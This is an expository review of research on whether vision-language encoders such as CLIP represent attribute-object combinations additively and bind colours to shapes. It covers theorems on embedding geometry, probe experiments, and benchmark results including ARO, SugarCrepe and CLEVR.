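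y(c₁, …, c_k) = u₁(c₁) + … + u_k(c_k),

where c_i is the value of factor i, and the difference directions of any two factors are perpendicular:

(u_i(1) − u_i(0)) · (u_j(1) − u_j(0)) = 0 for i ≠ j.

The direction from blue to red must therefore be at right angles to the direction from sphere to cube. The theorem does not require directions within a single factor, such as colour, to be at right angles, so with more than two colours, red and green could lie in similar directions.

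Two factors, colour and shape, are enough to follow the proof. The permitted training sets are any three of the four combinations. If the blue sphere is missing, the blue cube is the only blue example, so it must be a support vector, an example that lies at the edge of the margin and helps fix the boundary. Each of the other combinations is likewise the only example of its colour in one of the training sets, and so a support vector there. By stability, the boundary and the margin are the same for all four sets. All four embeddings therefore lie exactly at the edge of the margin, two on each side, and the colour score doesn't depend on shape. By the same reasoning, the shape score doesn't depend on colour.

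A largest-margin boundary cuts the shortest line between the two groups in half, at a right angle. With the blue sphere missing, this line runs from the blue cube to the nearest point on the segment between the red cube and the red sphere, so the shape score can only stay the same or move towards "sphere" along it. With the red sphere missing instead, the line runs from a point on the segment between the two blue objects to the red cube, so the shape score can only stay the same or move towards "cube". The boundary and margin are the same in both cases, so the two lines have the same length and direction. The shape score therefore can't change along either line, and both must run from the blue cube to the red cube.

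The same argument for spheres gives the same step from blue to red, so the four embeddings form a parallelogram and are therefore additive. The colour step is perpendicular to the colour boundary, and the shape step is parallel to it because it leaves the colour score unchanged. The two steps are therefore perpendicular, which makes the parallelogram a rectangle. With more factors, the embeddings form a box.

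Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that any box satisfies all three conditions. In a box, the shortest distance between red and blue examples is the length of the colour step, because any difference in shape is perpendicular to that step and adds to the distance. The grid contains 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in colour, so a training set with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations must include both members of at least one pair. That pair determines the boundary, so every permitted training set produces the same probe.

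### What the theorem asks of a real encoder

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on stability, because perfect accuracy alone implies much less. Uselis and colleagues construct sets of embeddings that linear probes classify perfectly, even though sums of value vectors explain as little as 32% of the embeddings' variation. Perfect classification only requires each embedding to lie somewhere in the correct region.

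Probes can transfer perfectly to new combinations even if the embeddings don't form an exact box. If one corner of the rectangle moves slightly, the boundaries learned from the different training sets also move slightly, but each still correctly classifies the corner missing from its training set. Exact right angles are necessary only if the probes have to agree exactly, which few users need. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work. Until someone works these out, the theorem doesn't show how far from a box the embeddings can be before probes start to fail.

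The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed and only the probes are retrained. Nobody retrains CLIP's text vectors on different sets of combinations, so a user who searches with phrases has no second probe to compare with the first, and the argument applies to such searches only by analogy. Real factors usually have more than two values. Uselis and colleagues test the natural extension of the result to such factors but don't prove it.

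### How many dimensions are necessary

Divisibility sets a minimum for the number of dimensions. If linear probes are to classify k factors correctly in every combination, the embeddings need at least k dimensions:

d ≥ k.

With two values per factor, each probe divides the space in two. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three such factors have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. In general, k boundaries in d dimensions create at most

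C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from k. When d is smaller than k, this is less than the 2^k that the combinations require.

The number of values per factor doesn't affect the minimum. Ten sizes can lie along a single line at positions 1 to 10. If the probe for size j gives the score 2jx − j² at position x, this equals x² − (j − x)², which is highest when j = x. This picks the best size for each picture, but the score for a given size varies with the position, so the scores aren't suitable for a common threshold. If each probe must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent, the minimum rises to

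d ≥ 1 + k(n − 1),

where n is the number of values per factor. A 768-dimensional CLIP embedding could satisfy the weaker requirement for up to 768 factors, whatever the number of values, but the stronger one for only 85 factors with ten values each. Perpendicular directions also run out at 768 factors, which puts the theorem at odds with superposition.

Training doesn't necessarily reach the minimum number of dimensions. Uselis and colleagues optimised probes and embeddings directly, without pictures, and looked for the smallest space in which the probes were at least 99% accurate. The probes needed about k dimensions when the loss compared a factor's values with each other, as CLIP's loss compares captions. They needed about 2k when the loss treated each value as a separate yes-or-no decision, as SigLIP's does. Restricting the vectors to length one added roughly one more dimension.

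### How close CLIP, SigLIP and DINO come

Uselis and colleagues measured additivity and orthogonality in several generations of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders, using three image datasets in which every factor is known. dSprites varies six factors of simple 2D shapes, MPI3D varies seven factors of objects in front of a camera, and PUG-Animal places 68 animals against 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures. For each factor, they trained a linear probe on 10% of the combinations and tested it on unseen combinations.

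How new these combinations are depends on the dataset. With six or seven factors, a random tenth of the grid includes practically every pairing of two values, so a probe on dSprites has been trained on many red squares, though perhaps none of that size at that angle and position. On PUG-Animal, each animal appears against each background only nine times, so a random tenth would miss about 39% of these pairings. This makes PUG-Animal a much closer test of whether a probe can detect a red cube without having been trained on one. The reported accuracy is also an average over separate probes. If six probes were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, all six would be right for only 53% of pictures.

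The researchers measured additivity with R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that sums of value vectors explain. They first removed the parts of the embeddings that the probes don't use and rescaled the rest so that every direction had equal weight. They then calculated the value vectors with Trager's averaging formula. Without rescaling, one strong factor can make R² high even when others fail. In one constructed example, the embeddings contained nothing about the second factor, but R² was 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

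The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and randomly initialised ones between 0.12 and 0.42. The ranges overlap because they cover different datasets; within each dataset, every trained encoder scored higher than the random one. Sums therefore explain about half of the variation that the probes can use in trained encoders. Some of that comes from the architecture and the images, since randomly initialised encoders also score above zero.

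The remaining half is harder to interpret. On dSprites, the factors fully determine the picture, so whatever the sums miss must be an interaction between factors. Uselis and colleagues conclude that this half has no particular structure because they found it spread over many dimensions with none dominant, but a real interaction can also be spread this way.

The evidence that different factors have perpendicular directions is stronger. The average absolute cosine between value vectors of different factors was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained encoders, compared with 0.32 in a random one. These directions are nearly perpendicular, but less so than unrelated random directions, which would average about 0.03 in 768 dimensions. Within a factor the average was 0.53 to 0.55, partly because some factors have few values, and the absolute cosine is always 1 when a factor has only two. On ImageNet-AO, a set of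 images whose captions each pair an adjective with a noun, the researchers used 80 adjectives and 80 nouns. CLIP's average was 0.10 between nouns and 0.14 between adjectives, compared with 0.07 between a noun and an adjective.

Encoders with a higher R² were also more accurate on new combinations. This held on all three datasets and for training sets from 0.1% to 99.9% of the grid, although the relationship flattened where accuracy was close to perfect. The correlation fits the theory, but it doesn't show that additivity causes the accuracy, because larger encoders with better training data may do better on both.

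The two measures aren't fully independent either. R² depends on which parts of the embedding the probes use, and it rose as the probes were trained on more combinations, although the encoders stayed the same. A badly trained probe could therefore lower both R² and accuracy. Uselis and colleagues found the same relationship when they used text vectors as probes on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO. This is better evidence because the text vectors involve no training on the pictures. Both datasets are also newer than the original CLIP models and contain many unnatural combinations, which are unlikely to have been in CLIP's training data.

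### The same change in different kinds of picture

Every picture in dSprites is a flat shape on a plain background, so a direction that works across the whole dataset may still fail on other kinds of picture. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether the change in embedding from two to three has the same direction in four kinds of picture, which they call regimes: handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. This condition is weaker than requiring each embedding to be the sum of a vector for the number and a vector for the regime, which would also make the change the same length in all four.

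Within each regime, they matched pictures of two with similar pictures of three and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then measured how well each difference lined up with the average of the others, or with the average from another regime, and compared the result with differences between random pictures. The table shows how often the alignment was significantly better than this baseline, over 46 encoders:

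| Change | Within a regime | Between regimes |
|---|---|---|
| dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| all ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

For attributes such as "wet", each regime is a kind of thing being described, so the low figure directly concerns composed concepts. A direction for "wet" learned from one kind of thing usually showed no detectable agreement with the change from dry to wet in another. Averaging over many nouns can still produce a vector for "wet", but that vector may not represent wetness well for any of them.

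Some of the low figures may be due to small samples. The attribute tests used 30 images for each value in each regime, compared with about 151 for dogs and horses, and the threshold for significance was stricter with more regimes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the change from foggy to sunny also had only 30 images and passed 85.5% of the time. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age and kinds of animal have similar visual cues across regimes, such as wrinkles or body shape, whereas three fingers and a written 3 have little in common.

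Agreement between regimes also varied by encoder. For the change from two to three, a Vision Transformer trained on labelled images showed no detectable agreement in 8 of 12 comparisons, while a CLIP encoder showed some in all 12. But CLIP's agreement was weak, with average cosines of 0.08 to 0.29 between regimes, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. Across the 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions between them. Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

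They also used the direction from one regime as a probe in another. Its accuracy was generally higher in encoders whose directions agreed better between regimes. They set the threshold using the mean embedding of ten labelled pictures from the new regime, five for each value. The experiment therefore tests whether the direction carries over, and using the probe on a new kind of picture still requires labelling a few examples.

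## Can a probe tell which attribute belongs to which object?

The grids in these experiments put a single object in each picture, so a probe for "red cube" could succeed without binding anything. An invented example shows how. Let red, blue, cube and sphere be perpendicular vectors of length one, and let a picture's embedding be the sum of the vectors for everything it shows. To look for a red cube, add the "red" score to the "cube" score:

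| Picture | red | cube | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blue cube | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| blue sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red cube beside blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red sphere beside blue cube | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the sum detects red cubes perfectly among single objects, but it also gives a false positive for a red sphere beside a blue cube.

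A better probe wouldn't help, because the last two pictures have the same embedding:

red + cube + blue + sphere = red + sphere + blue + cube.

If an embedding is just the sum of its concept vectors, a red cube with a blue sphere has the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere, so no decoder can separate them, however many layers it has. This is true whether or not the vectors are perpendicular, and rescaling the embeddings to length one leaves them equal. Adding more factors, such as vectors for "left" and "right", doesn't help either, because a red cube to the left of a blue sphere still has the same sum as a blue cube to the left of a red sphere.

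To separate the two pictures, the embedding must contain something that depends on colour and shape jointly. Suppose a scene's embedding is the sum of one vector per object, and write v(red, cube) for the vector of a red cube. The difference between the two pictures is then

v(red, cube) + v(blue, sphere) − v(red, sphere) − v(blue, cube).

This is the interaction that ideal words leave out. For the four vectors in the earlier worked example, it equals (0, −2), even though sums of value vectors account for about 95% of the four vectors' spread. A linear probe can therefore tell which attribute belongs to which object even when object vectors are nearly additive, as long as the interaction is large enough relative to the noise.

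*Is CLIP ideal?* argues that an embedding space like CLIP's can't represent which attribute belongs to which object if it also represents objects well. In the proof, the best embedding for a picture of two objects is as similar as possible to each object's own embedding and as dissimilar as possible to all the others, which makes it the rescaled sum of the two. The proof then assumes that an attribute shifts every object's embedding by the same vector, apart from random noise, so scenes that differ only in which object has which attribute get the same embedding. The paper concludes that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting the embeddings can't fix the problem. However, its condition for recognising objects requires only that the right ones score higher than the wrong ones. Many vectors near the optimum also meet this condition, and small differences between them could encode which colour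 goes with which shape. Experiments are needed to determine whether CLIP's embeddings contain such differences.

### CLIP as a bag of words

Early experiments suggested that models like CLIP don't track which attribute belongs to which object. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, introduced ARO, a benchmark that pairs photographs with a correct caption and a rearranged one. Its attribute test has 28,748 cases, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. BLIP, which doesn't keep its image and text encoders strictly separate, scored 88%. The test should, if anything, have inflated CLIP's score, because some ARO cases can be solved without any image encoder, as *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* notes. For example, "the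 open cat" is implausible whatever the picture shows.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also explained why earlier evaluations had missed the problem. In two standard datasets for matching pictures with captions, they shuffled the words of the captions or cut the pictures into pieces and rearranged them. Most models still found the right match almost as often as before. Ordinary retrieval therefore needs only a bag of words, an unordered list of the concepts present. CLIP's training loss is also a retrieval task, so it does little to make the model learn more than that. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP with rearranged captions as hard negatives, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, became a common baseline.

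CLIP's mistakes in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* show the same pattern. When CLIP chose a wrong label for a two-object scene, only the colour was wrong in 53% of cases, only the shape in 45%, and both in under 2%, although two of the four wrong labels were random combinations. CLIP did even worse on relations. Given five labels for pictures of a cylinder in front of a cube, it never chose the right one, but reliably chose a label that named the right objects in the wrong arrangement.

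### One probe for each kind of object

The probes of Koishigarina and colleagues, which predict the colour of one kind of object in a two-object scene, bypass the comparison between pictures and captions. Besides the image embeddings of CLEVR scenes, the researchers probed text embeddings and two collections of rendered animals. In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left is always blue or covered in grass, and the one on the right is always red or made of stone, so a probe could work out the attribute from the animal's position. They built PUG:SPARE, with 12 animals and eight colours, to remove this shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test scenes, with CLIP's accuracy at choosing between the right caption and the swapped one for comparison:

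| Scenes | Image probes | Text probes | CLIP choosing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | .96 | 1.00 | .58 |
| PUG:SPAR | .99 | .99 | .53 |
| PUG:SPARE | .95 | 1.00 | .50 |

With two smaller versions of CLIP, the image probes were right 90% to 98% of the time.

The test scenes were new pairings of coloured objects that had appeared in training. The CLEVR collection has 192 combinations of two objects, and the researchers reserved 19 of them for testing. If "brown cube and blue sphere" was among these, the training pictures still showed brown cubes beside other things. A probe that memorises bags of concepts would do badly on this split, because the training data usually includes the swapped scene, with a blue cube and a brown sphere, and the probe would therefore label the cube blue.

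The baseline for the probes should be higher than the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours, because a probe could identify the two colours in the scene from a perfect bag of words and guess between them. This would give 50% on PUG:SPARE, where the two animals never share a colour, and about 56% on CLEVR, where the two objects share a colour in one combination in eight. The image probes score far above both figures.

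For comparison, Koishigarina and colleagues also built an artificial bag-of-words model by resetting CLIP's encoders to random weights and training them to list the colours in a CLEVR scene without linking them to shapes. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Both figures exceed 56%, so even encoders trained only to list colours retain some information about the pairing. The image score is still far below CLIP's 0.96. The text result is less impressive because a caption states which colour goes with which shape, and an encoder may keep much of this information even if its training doesn't require it.

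### Crowded scenes

When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects in a scene from two to ten, probe accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for images but stayed above 0.8 for text. They suggest that images are harder because objects overlap and the encoder has to disentangle them, while captions already keep them apart as separate words. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, since a scene with ten objects and only three shapes usually contains several cubes, and the probe has to get all their colours right. An accuracy of 0.6 is still good evidence of binding, because such a scene contains about six of the eight colours on average, so a bag of words would be nearly useless for identifying the cubes' colours.

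Koishigarina and colleagues adapted another experiment from work by Campbell and colleagues on multimodal language models. Each picture is full of green spheres and red cubes, and the classifier must decide whether it also contains a red sphere. Psychologists call this conjunctive search, because only the combination of colour and shape distinguishes the target. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 800 pictures for each number of objects. Accuracy was above 80% for scenes of up to 35 objects, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers on an untrained encoder stayed at chance, and so did CLIP when it had to choose between captions with and without the red sphere.

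They conclude that the image embeddings aren't bags of words, since adding one red sphere hardly changes which concepts are common in the picture. However, a bag that kept exact counts could pass this test. Without the red sphere, the picture contains as many red things as cubes. With it, there is one more red thing than there are cubes, so comparing the two counts shows whether the sphere is there. CLIP seems unlikely to count 35 objects that precisely, but swapped scenes are the cleaner test because their counts are identical.

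### Correcting the text vectors with one matrix

If image and text embeddings both record the pairing but in different ways, a correction to one of them might make the comparison work. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with a method they call LABCLIP. It keeps both encoders frozen and replaces the usual score y · t with

y · (At),

where A is a square matrix. For the largest CLIP model they used, A has 768 rows and columns, or about 590,000 weights, compared with 428 million in CLIP itself. Training starts from the identity matrix, which leaves the text vectors as they are, and uses CLIP's own loss with one addition. For every caption in a batch, such as "red cube and blue sphere", the batch also contains the swapped version, "blue cube and red sphere", as a wrong answer.

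The matrix can't supply binding information that the embeddings lack. If t is the right caption's vector and t′ the swapped one's, the right caption wins by

y · A(t − t′).

If the text encoder gave both captions the same vector, this would be zero for every A. If the image encoder gave two swapped scenes the same vector, one caption would win for both. LABCLIP can therefore only succeed if both encoders distinguish the scenes. On test scenes, it chose the right caption almost as often as a version of CLIP in which training adjusted every weight:

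| Scenes | CLIP | LABCLIP | CLIP, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | .58 | .95 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | .53 | .97 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE | .50 | .94 | 1.00 |

It also did well at finding the right caption among all those in the collection, with accuracy rising from 0.36 to 0.93 on CLEVR and from 0.06 to 0.90 on PUG:SPARE. On CLEVR, the cosine between the image probes' weights and the text probes' weights was 0.20 before the correction and 0.75 after it.

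Multiplying by a matrix is a re-projection, one of the remedies that *Is CLIP ideal?* rules out. The paper's assumptions therefore can't hold for CLIP's embeddings of these scenes.

LABCLIP scored the same without swapped captions, 0.95 on CLEVR and 0.90 on PUG:SPARE. This is not very surprising for CLEVR, which has only 192 possible captions for two objects, so a large batch will often contain both "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" anyway.

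### Why an earlier study found much worse results

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* had also trained CLIP on scenes with two objects, but reached a much more negative conclusion. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 87% on the colour-shape pairs in the training data, but on new pairs it lowered accuracy from the frozen model's 31% to 0.25%. Changing the text encoder didn't help either. A model that represents each adjective as a matrix and multiplies it by the noun's vector reached 99% on the training pairs and 0.08% on new ones.

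Koishigarina and colleagues found that the difference lies in how the two studies split their data. The earlier study kept whole colour-shape pairs out of training, so a model tested on red cubes had not been trained on any. LABCLIP scored 1.29% when they trained it on this split, and 94.3% when they reshuffled the same dataset so that every pair occurred somewhere in training.

A score of 1% where guessing gives 20% means that the model nearly always prefers a wrong label, probably because training never rewarded the right one. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the labels "red sphere" and "yellow cube" were familiar, while "red cube" was new. But a preference for familiar labels can't fully explain the score. One of the earlier study's methods, which tunes the vectors for the words in the prompt, included a correction for this preference. The correction raised accuracy on new single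 objects from 89% to 96% but did not improve accuracy with two objects.

Koishigarina and colleagues describe CLIP's problem as misalignment, but this result suggests more than a rotation between two spaces that record pairings by the same general rule. If that were the only problem, a matrix learned from some pairs would also correct the rest. Instead, it seems to need examples of each pair. Uselis and colleagues explain that the probes succeed because scene embeddings are nearly sums of object vectors, but they also find no simple rule by which CLIP builds those object vectors from colours and shapes. The embeddings contain the information about red cubes, but a user needs pictures or captions of red cubes to train on in order to extract it.

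### Results on photographs

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained LABCLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested it on ARO and SugarCrepe. SugarCrepe is a later benchmark whose wrong captions are meant to be fluent and sensible. All the models in this table are versions of a small CLIP model:

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | LABCLIP | LABCLIP without rearranged captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
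| ARO, attributes | .63 | .71 | .69 | .64 |
| ARO, relations | .63 | .81 | .82 | .59 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | .62 | .75 | .74 | .69 |

A single matrix performs almost as well as NegCLIP, whose training adjusted all 151 million weights. But the score of 0.69 on attributes is far below the 0.95 on CLEVR, and the gains on ARO disappear without rearranged captions in training. More than half of the gain on SugarCrepe's swaps remains without them, so training on COCO alone accounts for much of that gain.

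Training on rearranged captions can also teach the matrix to lower the score of any caption that sounds scrambled, whatever the picture shows. This is possible because image embeddings share a mean μ, so each score includes a term, μ · (At), that depends only on the caption. The rearranged COCO captions make this easy because they contain phrases such as "a red moped on a helmet man". The synthetic scenes don't allow this shortcut, because each swapped caption is correct for some other picture. The results on those scenes are therefore good evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain the pairing, but the gains on ARO may partly come from better detection of implausible captions.

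The correction also made the small CLIP model worse at classifying ImageNet pictures by comparing them with phrases. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 46% with the matrix trained on COCO, and to 51% with one trained on CC3M, a collection of web images. NegCLIP scored 53%. Ten points is a considerable loss, although Koishigarina and colleagues call LABCLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects. A search engine could avoid this loss by keeping both sets of text vectors and using the corrected ones only for queries about several objects, since the correction doesn't change the stored image embeddings.

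Gains from training on altered captions often fail to carry over to other tests. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested many models trained this way on SugarCrepe and on SugarCrepe++, where two correct captions must both score higher than the wrong one. One of these models, CE-CLIP, scored 74.9% on SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 62.7% for the small CLIP model. On SugarCrepe++, CE-CLIP scored 34.3%, about chance, while CLIP scored 45.7%, so CE-CLIP had apparently learned what SugarCrepe's wrong captions look like.

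Pham and colleagues therefore avoid wrong captions. They extract short noun phrases such as "a red couch" from ordinary captions and fine-tune SigLIP to match each phrase with the picture. They reason that a long caption is easy to match as a bag of words, but many pictures contain a couch and something red without containing a red couch. On swapped attributes, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.8% on SugarCrepe and from 56.3% to 66.2% on SugarCrepe++. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures reached 74.2% on SugarCrepe.

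### Newer encoders

On benchmarks of this kind, newer encoders look better at binding than CLIP. SigLIP 2 scores 71.9% on the swaps in SugarCrepe and 57.9% on those in SugarCrepe++. Results differ on controlled scenes. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria et al., 2026) tests models on rendered pairs of CLEVR scenes that differ only in a swap of colour, size, material or quantity. Each pair comes with two captions, and a model passes only if it matches both pictures to the right captions and both captions to the right pictures. A model that scored matches at random would pass 16.7% of the time.

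They tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, another recent model with separate image and text encoders. With the usual cosine between whole-picture and whole-caption embeddings, all of them fell below that level. The table gives the percentage of pairs passed:

| Encoder | Whole picture, all swaps | Whole picture, colour | Matching regions, colour | Matching regions, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
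| CLIP | 1.4 | 1.5 | 76.5 | 4.7 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5 | 3.7 | 94.9 | 7.1 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 | 6.0 | 96.2 | 18.1 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 8.5 | 5.9 | 91.3 | 16.9 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 3.8 | 5.8 | 97.4 | 6.7 |

Scores below chance show that the pairing affects the cosine less than incidental differences between the pictures or the captions do. This is also true of larger models. The scores don't mean that the encoders prefer the wrong captions, because a model fails whenever one caption scores higher with both pictures, even if the model slightly prefers the right matches.

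The two columns on the right show results from a method that leaves the encoders unchanged. It cuts the picture into many overlapping crops and the caption into phrases such as "red cube", finds the best crop for each phrase, and averages the scores. This solves colour swaps almost completely, because in a crop with one object, the colour can only belong to that object. It helps little with size, probably because the method enlarges each crop to the encoder's standard input size, which makes a small cube look like a large one.

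Miranda and colleagues then trained a small transformer to learn the matching instead of prescribing it. They trained it on photographs with captions, kept the encoders frozen, and tested it on the rendered scenes. When it received only the embeddings of the whole picture and the whole caption, it passed 1.2% of pairs with CLIP and at most 1.9% with Perception Encoder. When it received the vectors of all the patches and all the words, it passed up to 15.1% with CLIP and 30.0% with Perception Encoder. NegCLIP passed 1.8%, so its advantage on photographs didn't carry over to these scenes. *Is CLIP ideal?* reports a similar benefit from a small network that takes the cosines between every patch and every word as input. On a test with four options, the network raised CLIP's accuracy from 20% to 40%, while SigLIP scored 13%.

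Miranda and colleagues blame the comparison of whole-picture vectors. Pham and colleagues go further, arguing that pooling a picture into one vector completely destroys the link between attributes and objects, but the probes on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE contradict this. Pooling still loses a lot of the binding information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found nearly all of it in the spatial tokens but less than half in the summary token, where most of it needs a quadratic probe.

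It is unclear why a single matrix recovers the pairing from CLIP's whole-picture vectors on CLEVR, while a far more flexible transformer fails on the same kind of scene. The main difference is the training data, since LABCLIP's matrix was trained on CLEVR scenes and the transformer on photographs. One explanation is that CLIP's vectors record the pairing differently in different kinds of picture. Another is that captions of photographs rarely require a model to learn the pairing. Training LABCLIP's matrix on PUG:SPARE and testing it on CLEVR might distinguish these explanations, if the colours were the same and the captions covered both animals and shapes. Training it on photographs and testing it on the rendered scenes would not distinguish them.

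## Is a combination stored as a sum or as a product?

A probe can match colours to shapes in a scene only if the embedding contains something that depends on both at once. Multiplication is the simplest arithmetic that produces this. In an invented example, red has the number 1 and blue has −1, while cube has 1 and sphere has −1. For each object in a scene, multiply its two numbers, then add up the results:

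| Scene | colours added up | shapes added up | products added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube and blue sphere | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| blue cube and red sphere | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The colour values and the shape values each add up to 0 in both scenes, but the products of colour and shape add up to 2 in one scene and −2 in the other. If one entry of the embedding contains the sum of these products, a linear probe can separate the scenes using that entry. An embedding can therefore involve both operations, by adding object vectors that each contain the product of that object's colour and shape values.

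With two colours and two shapes, every interaction has this product form. The residuals in the earlier worked example are (0, −0.5) times the products above. Larger grids are more informative because their interactions need not have this form. With 50 colours and 50 shapes, each entry of the embedding could involve 2,500 unrelated numbers, one per combination. A product rule needs only 100 numbers per entry, one for each colour and one for each shape, and it also applies to combinations missing from the data.

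### Scenes as sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues tested whether a scene's embedding is a sum of object vectors. They estimated the vector for a red cube by averaging the embeddings of all two-object scenes that contain one. They also tried separate averages for each position the object can have, such as first or second in a caption. The table shows R², the share of the variation between scenes that the sums explain:

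| Embeddings | One vector per object | One per object and position |
|---|---|---|
| captions, CLIP | .90 | .92 |
| captions, untrained encoder | .47 | .69 |
| PUG:SPARE pictures, CLIP | .75 | .84 |
| PUG:SPARE pictures, DINOv2 | .78 | .86 |
| PUG:SPARE pictures, untrained encoder | .47 | .53 |
| CLEVR pictures, CLIP | .78 | .83 |

CLIP's embeddings are close to sums, but training accounts for only part of this. An untrained image encoder scores about .5, probably because two objects that don't overlap occupy separate pixels, so the picture itself is nearly a sum. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, scores as high as CLIP.

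If scenes are sums, it should be possible to replace an object by arithmetic:

new embedding = scene − v(red, cube) + v(green, cube).

Each average also includes the typical partner of the object, but this nearly cancels in the difference. Uselis and colleagues made such edits and checked whether the closest embedding of a real scene was the intended one. They report these success rates for a small CLIP model on CLEVR:

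| Object vectors come from | Scene's objects share no value | Scene's objects share a colour or shape |
|---|---|---|
| two-object scenes | 1.00 | .38 |
| pictures of single objects | .97 | .08 |

The results in the left column are impressive, especially the 97% for vectors from pictures that never showed two objects together. The right column shows where the sum fails. Uselis and colleagues suggest that objects with a common value interfere because their vectors overlap. One possible explanation is that CLIP represents the presence of red more strongly than the number of red objects. Subtracting the vector for a red cube would then also remove the red of a sphere in the same scene. This would fit their finding that weaker edits often work better when objects share a value.

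The edits are modest evidence about binding, because each one changed a single value. The difference between a red cube's vector and a green cube's may be mostly the difference between red and green, and the untouched object keeps its colour and shape.

With three objects, the sums explained 72% of the variation on CLEVR, and 70% when objects partly hid each other. The researchers also used an image generator to make 625 realistic product photos of two objects with printed patterns, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. The sum of two object vectors was closest to the right scene 54% of the time, and edits succeeded 68% of the time. Both rates are far above chance (0.16%) but well below the results on rendered shapes.

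### What remains after subtracting colours and shapes

A sum of value vectors, without object vectors, also explains much of the variation. It explains 71% on PUG:SPARE, compared with 84% for object vectors, and 84% for captions, compared with 92%. These figures adjust for position. Without that adjustment, the gap on PUG:SPARE widens to 30% against 75%, so the share attributed to combinations depends heavily on how one estimates the vectors.

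To find out which part of the embedding the probes rely on, Uselis and colleagues subtracted either the value vectors or the object vectors from each scene and trained new linear probes on what was left. A probe for values had to rank every value in the scene above every absent one, and a probe for objects had to do the same for whole objects:

| Image embeddings | Values | Objects |
|---|---|---|
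| CLIP, unchanged | .94 | .96 |
| CLIP without value vectors | .05 | .85 |
| CLIP without object vectors | .02 | .01 |
| untrained encoder, unchanged | .76 | .71 |
| untrained encoder without value vectors | .06 | .66 |
| untrained encoder without object vectors | .04 | .00 |

After the subtraction, linear probes can hardly recover any colour or species, yet they still recover most of the objects (.85), so they must be using the interaction between colour and species. The paper's supplement reports lower figures for two image datasets, with drops from .88 to .73 on PUG:SPARE and from .93 to .77 on CLEVR, but the pattern is the same.

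The drop to .01 is almost inevitable, though it looks more dramatic. An object's vector is the average of the scenes that contain it. After these averages are subtracted, scenes with a red cube have nearly the same mean as scenes without one, so a linear probe has almost nothing left to separate them by. As a control, the researchers subtracted the wrong objects' vectors, and object accuracy stayed at .92. However, they always used the same wrong vector for a given object, so the subtraction itself adds information about which object was there. In the untrained encoder, this subtraction raised object accuracy from .71 to .88.

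The untrained encoder also keeps most of its object accuracy after the value vectors are removed. Some interaction between colour and shape therefore arises in any network with non-linear layers, even without training. Training makes the objects easier to read, but being able to read an interaction doesn't by itself show that CLIP learned a method of binding.

### Predicting the embedding of a new combination

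If CLIP builds object vectors by a rule, someone who knows the rule could work out the embedding of a red cube from other objects that are red or cubes. Uselis and colleagues looked for such a rule by training a small neural network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from only a list of its values, such as red, cube, blue and sphere. They trained the network on scenes made from 10% to 90% of the possible objects and tested it on scenes made entirely from the rest. They scored its predictions by applying linear probes trained on real embeddings.

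The predicted embeddings contained the right values over 80% of the time once training covered more than 30% of the objects, but they rarely contained the right objects. The best result was 17% for CLIP's image encoder, 10% for DINOv2 and 21% for CLIP's text encoder, even though the researchers chose the network that scored best on the test scenes. If two objects differ in colour and shape, knowing all the values still leaves four possible combinations, and ranking these at random puts the right two on top one time in six, or 17%. The network had apparently learned nothing useful about how CLIP combines values. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

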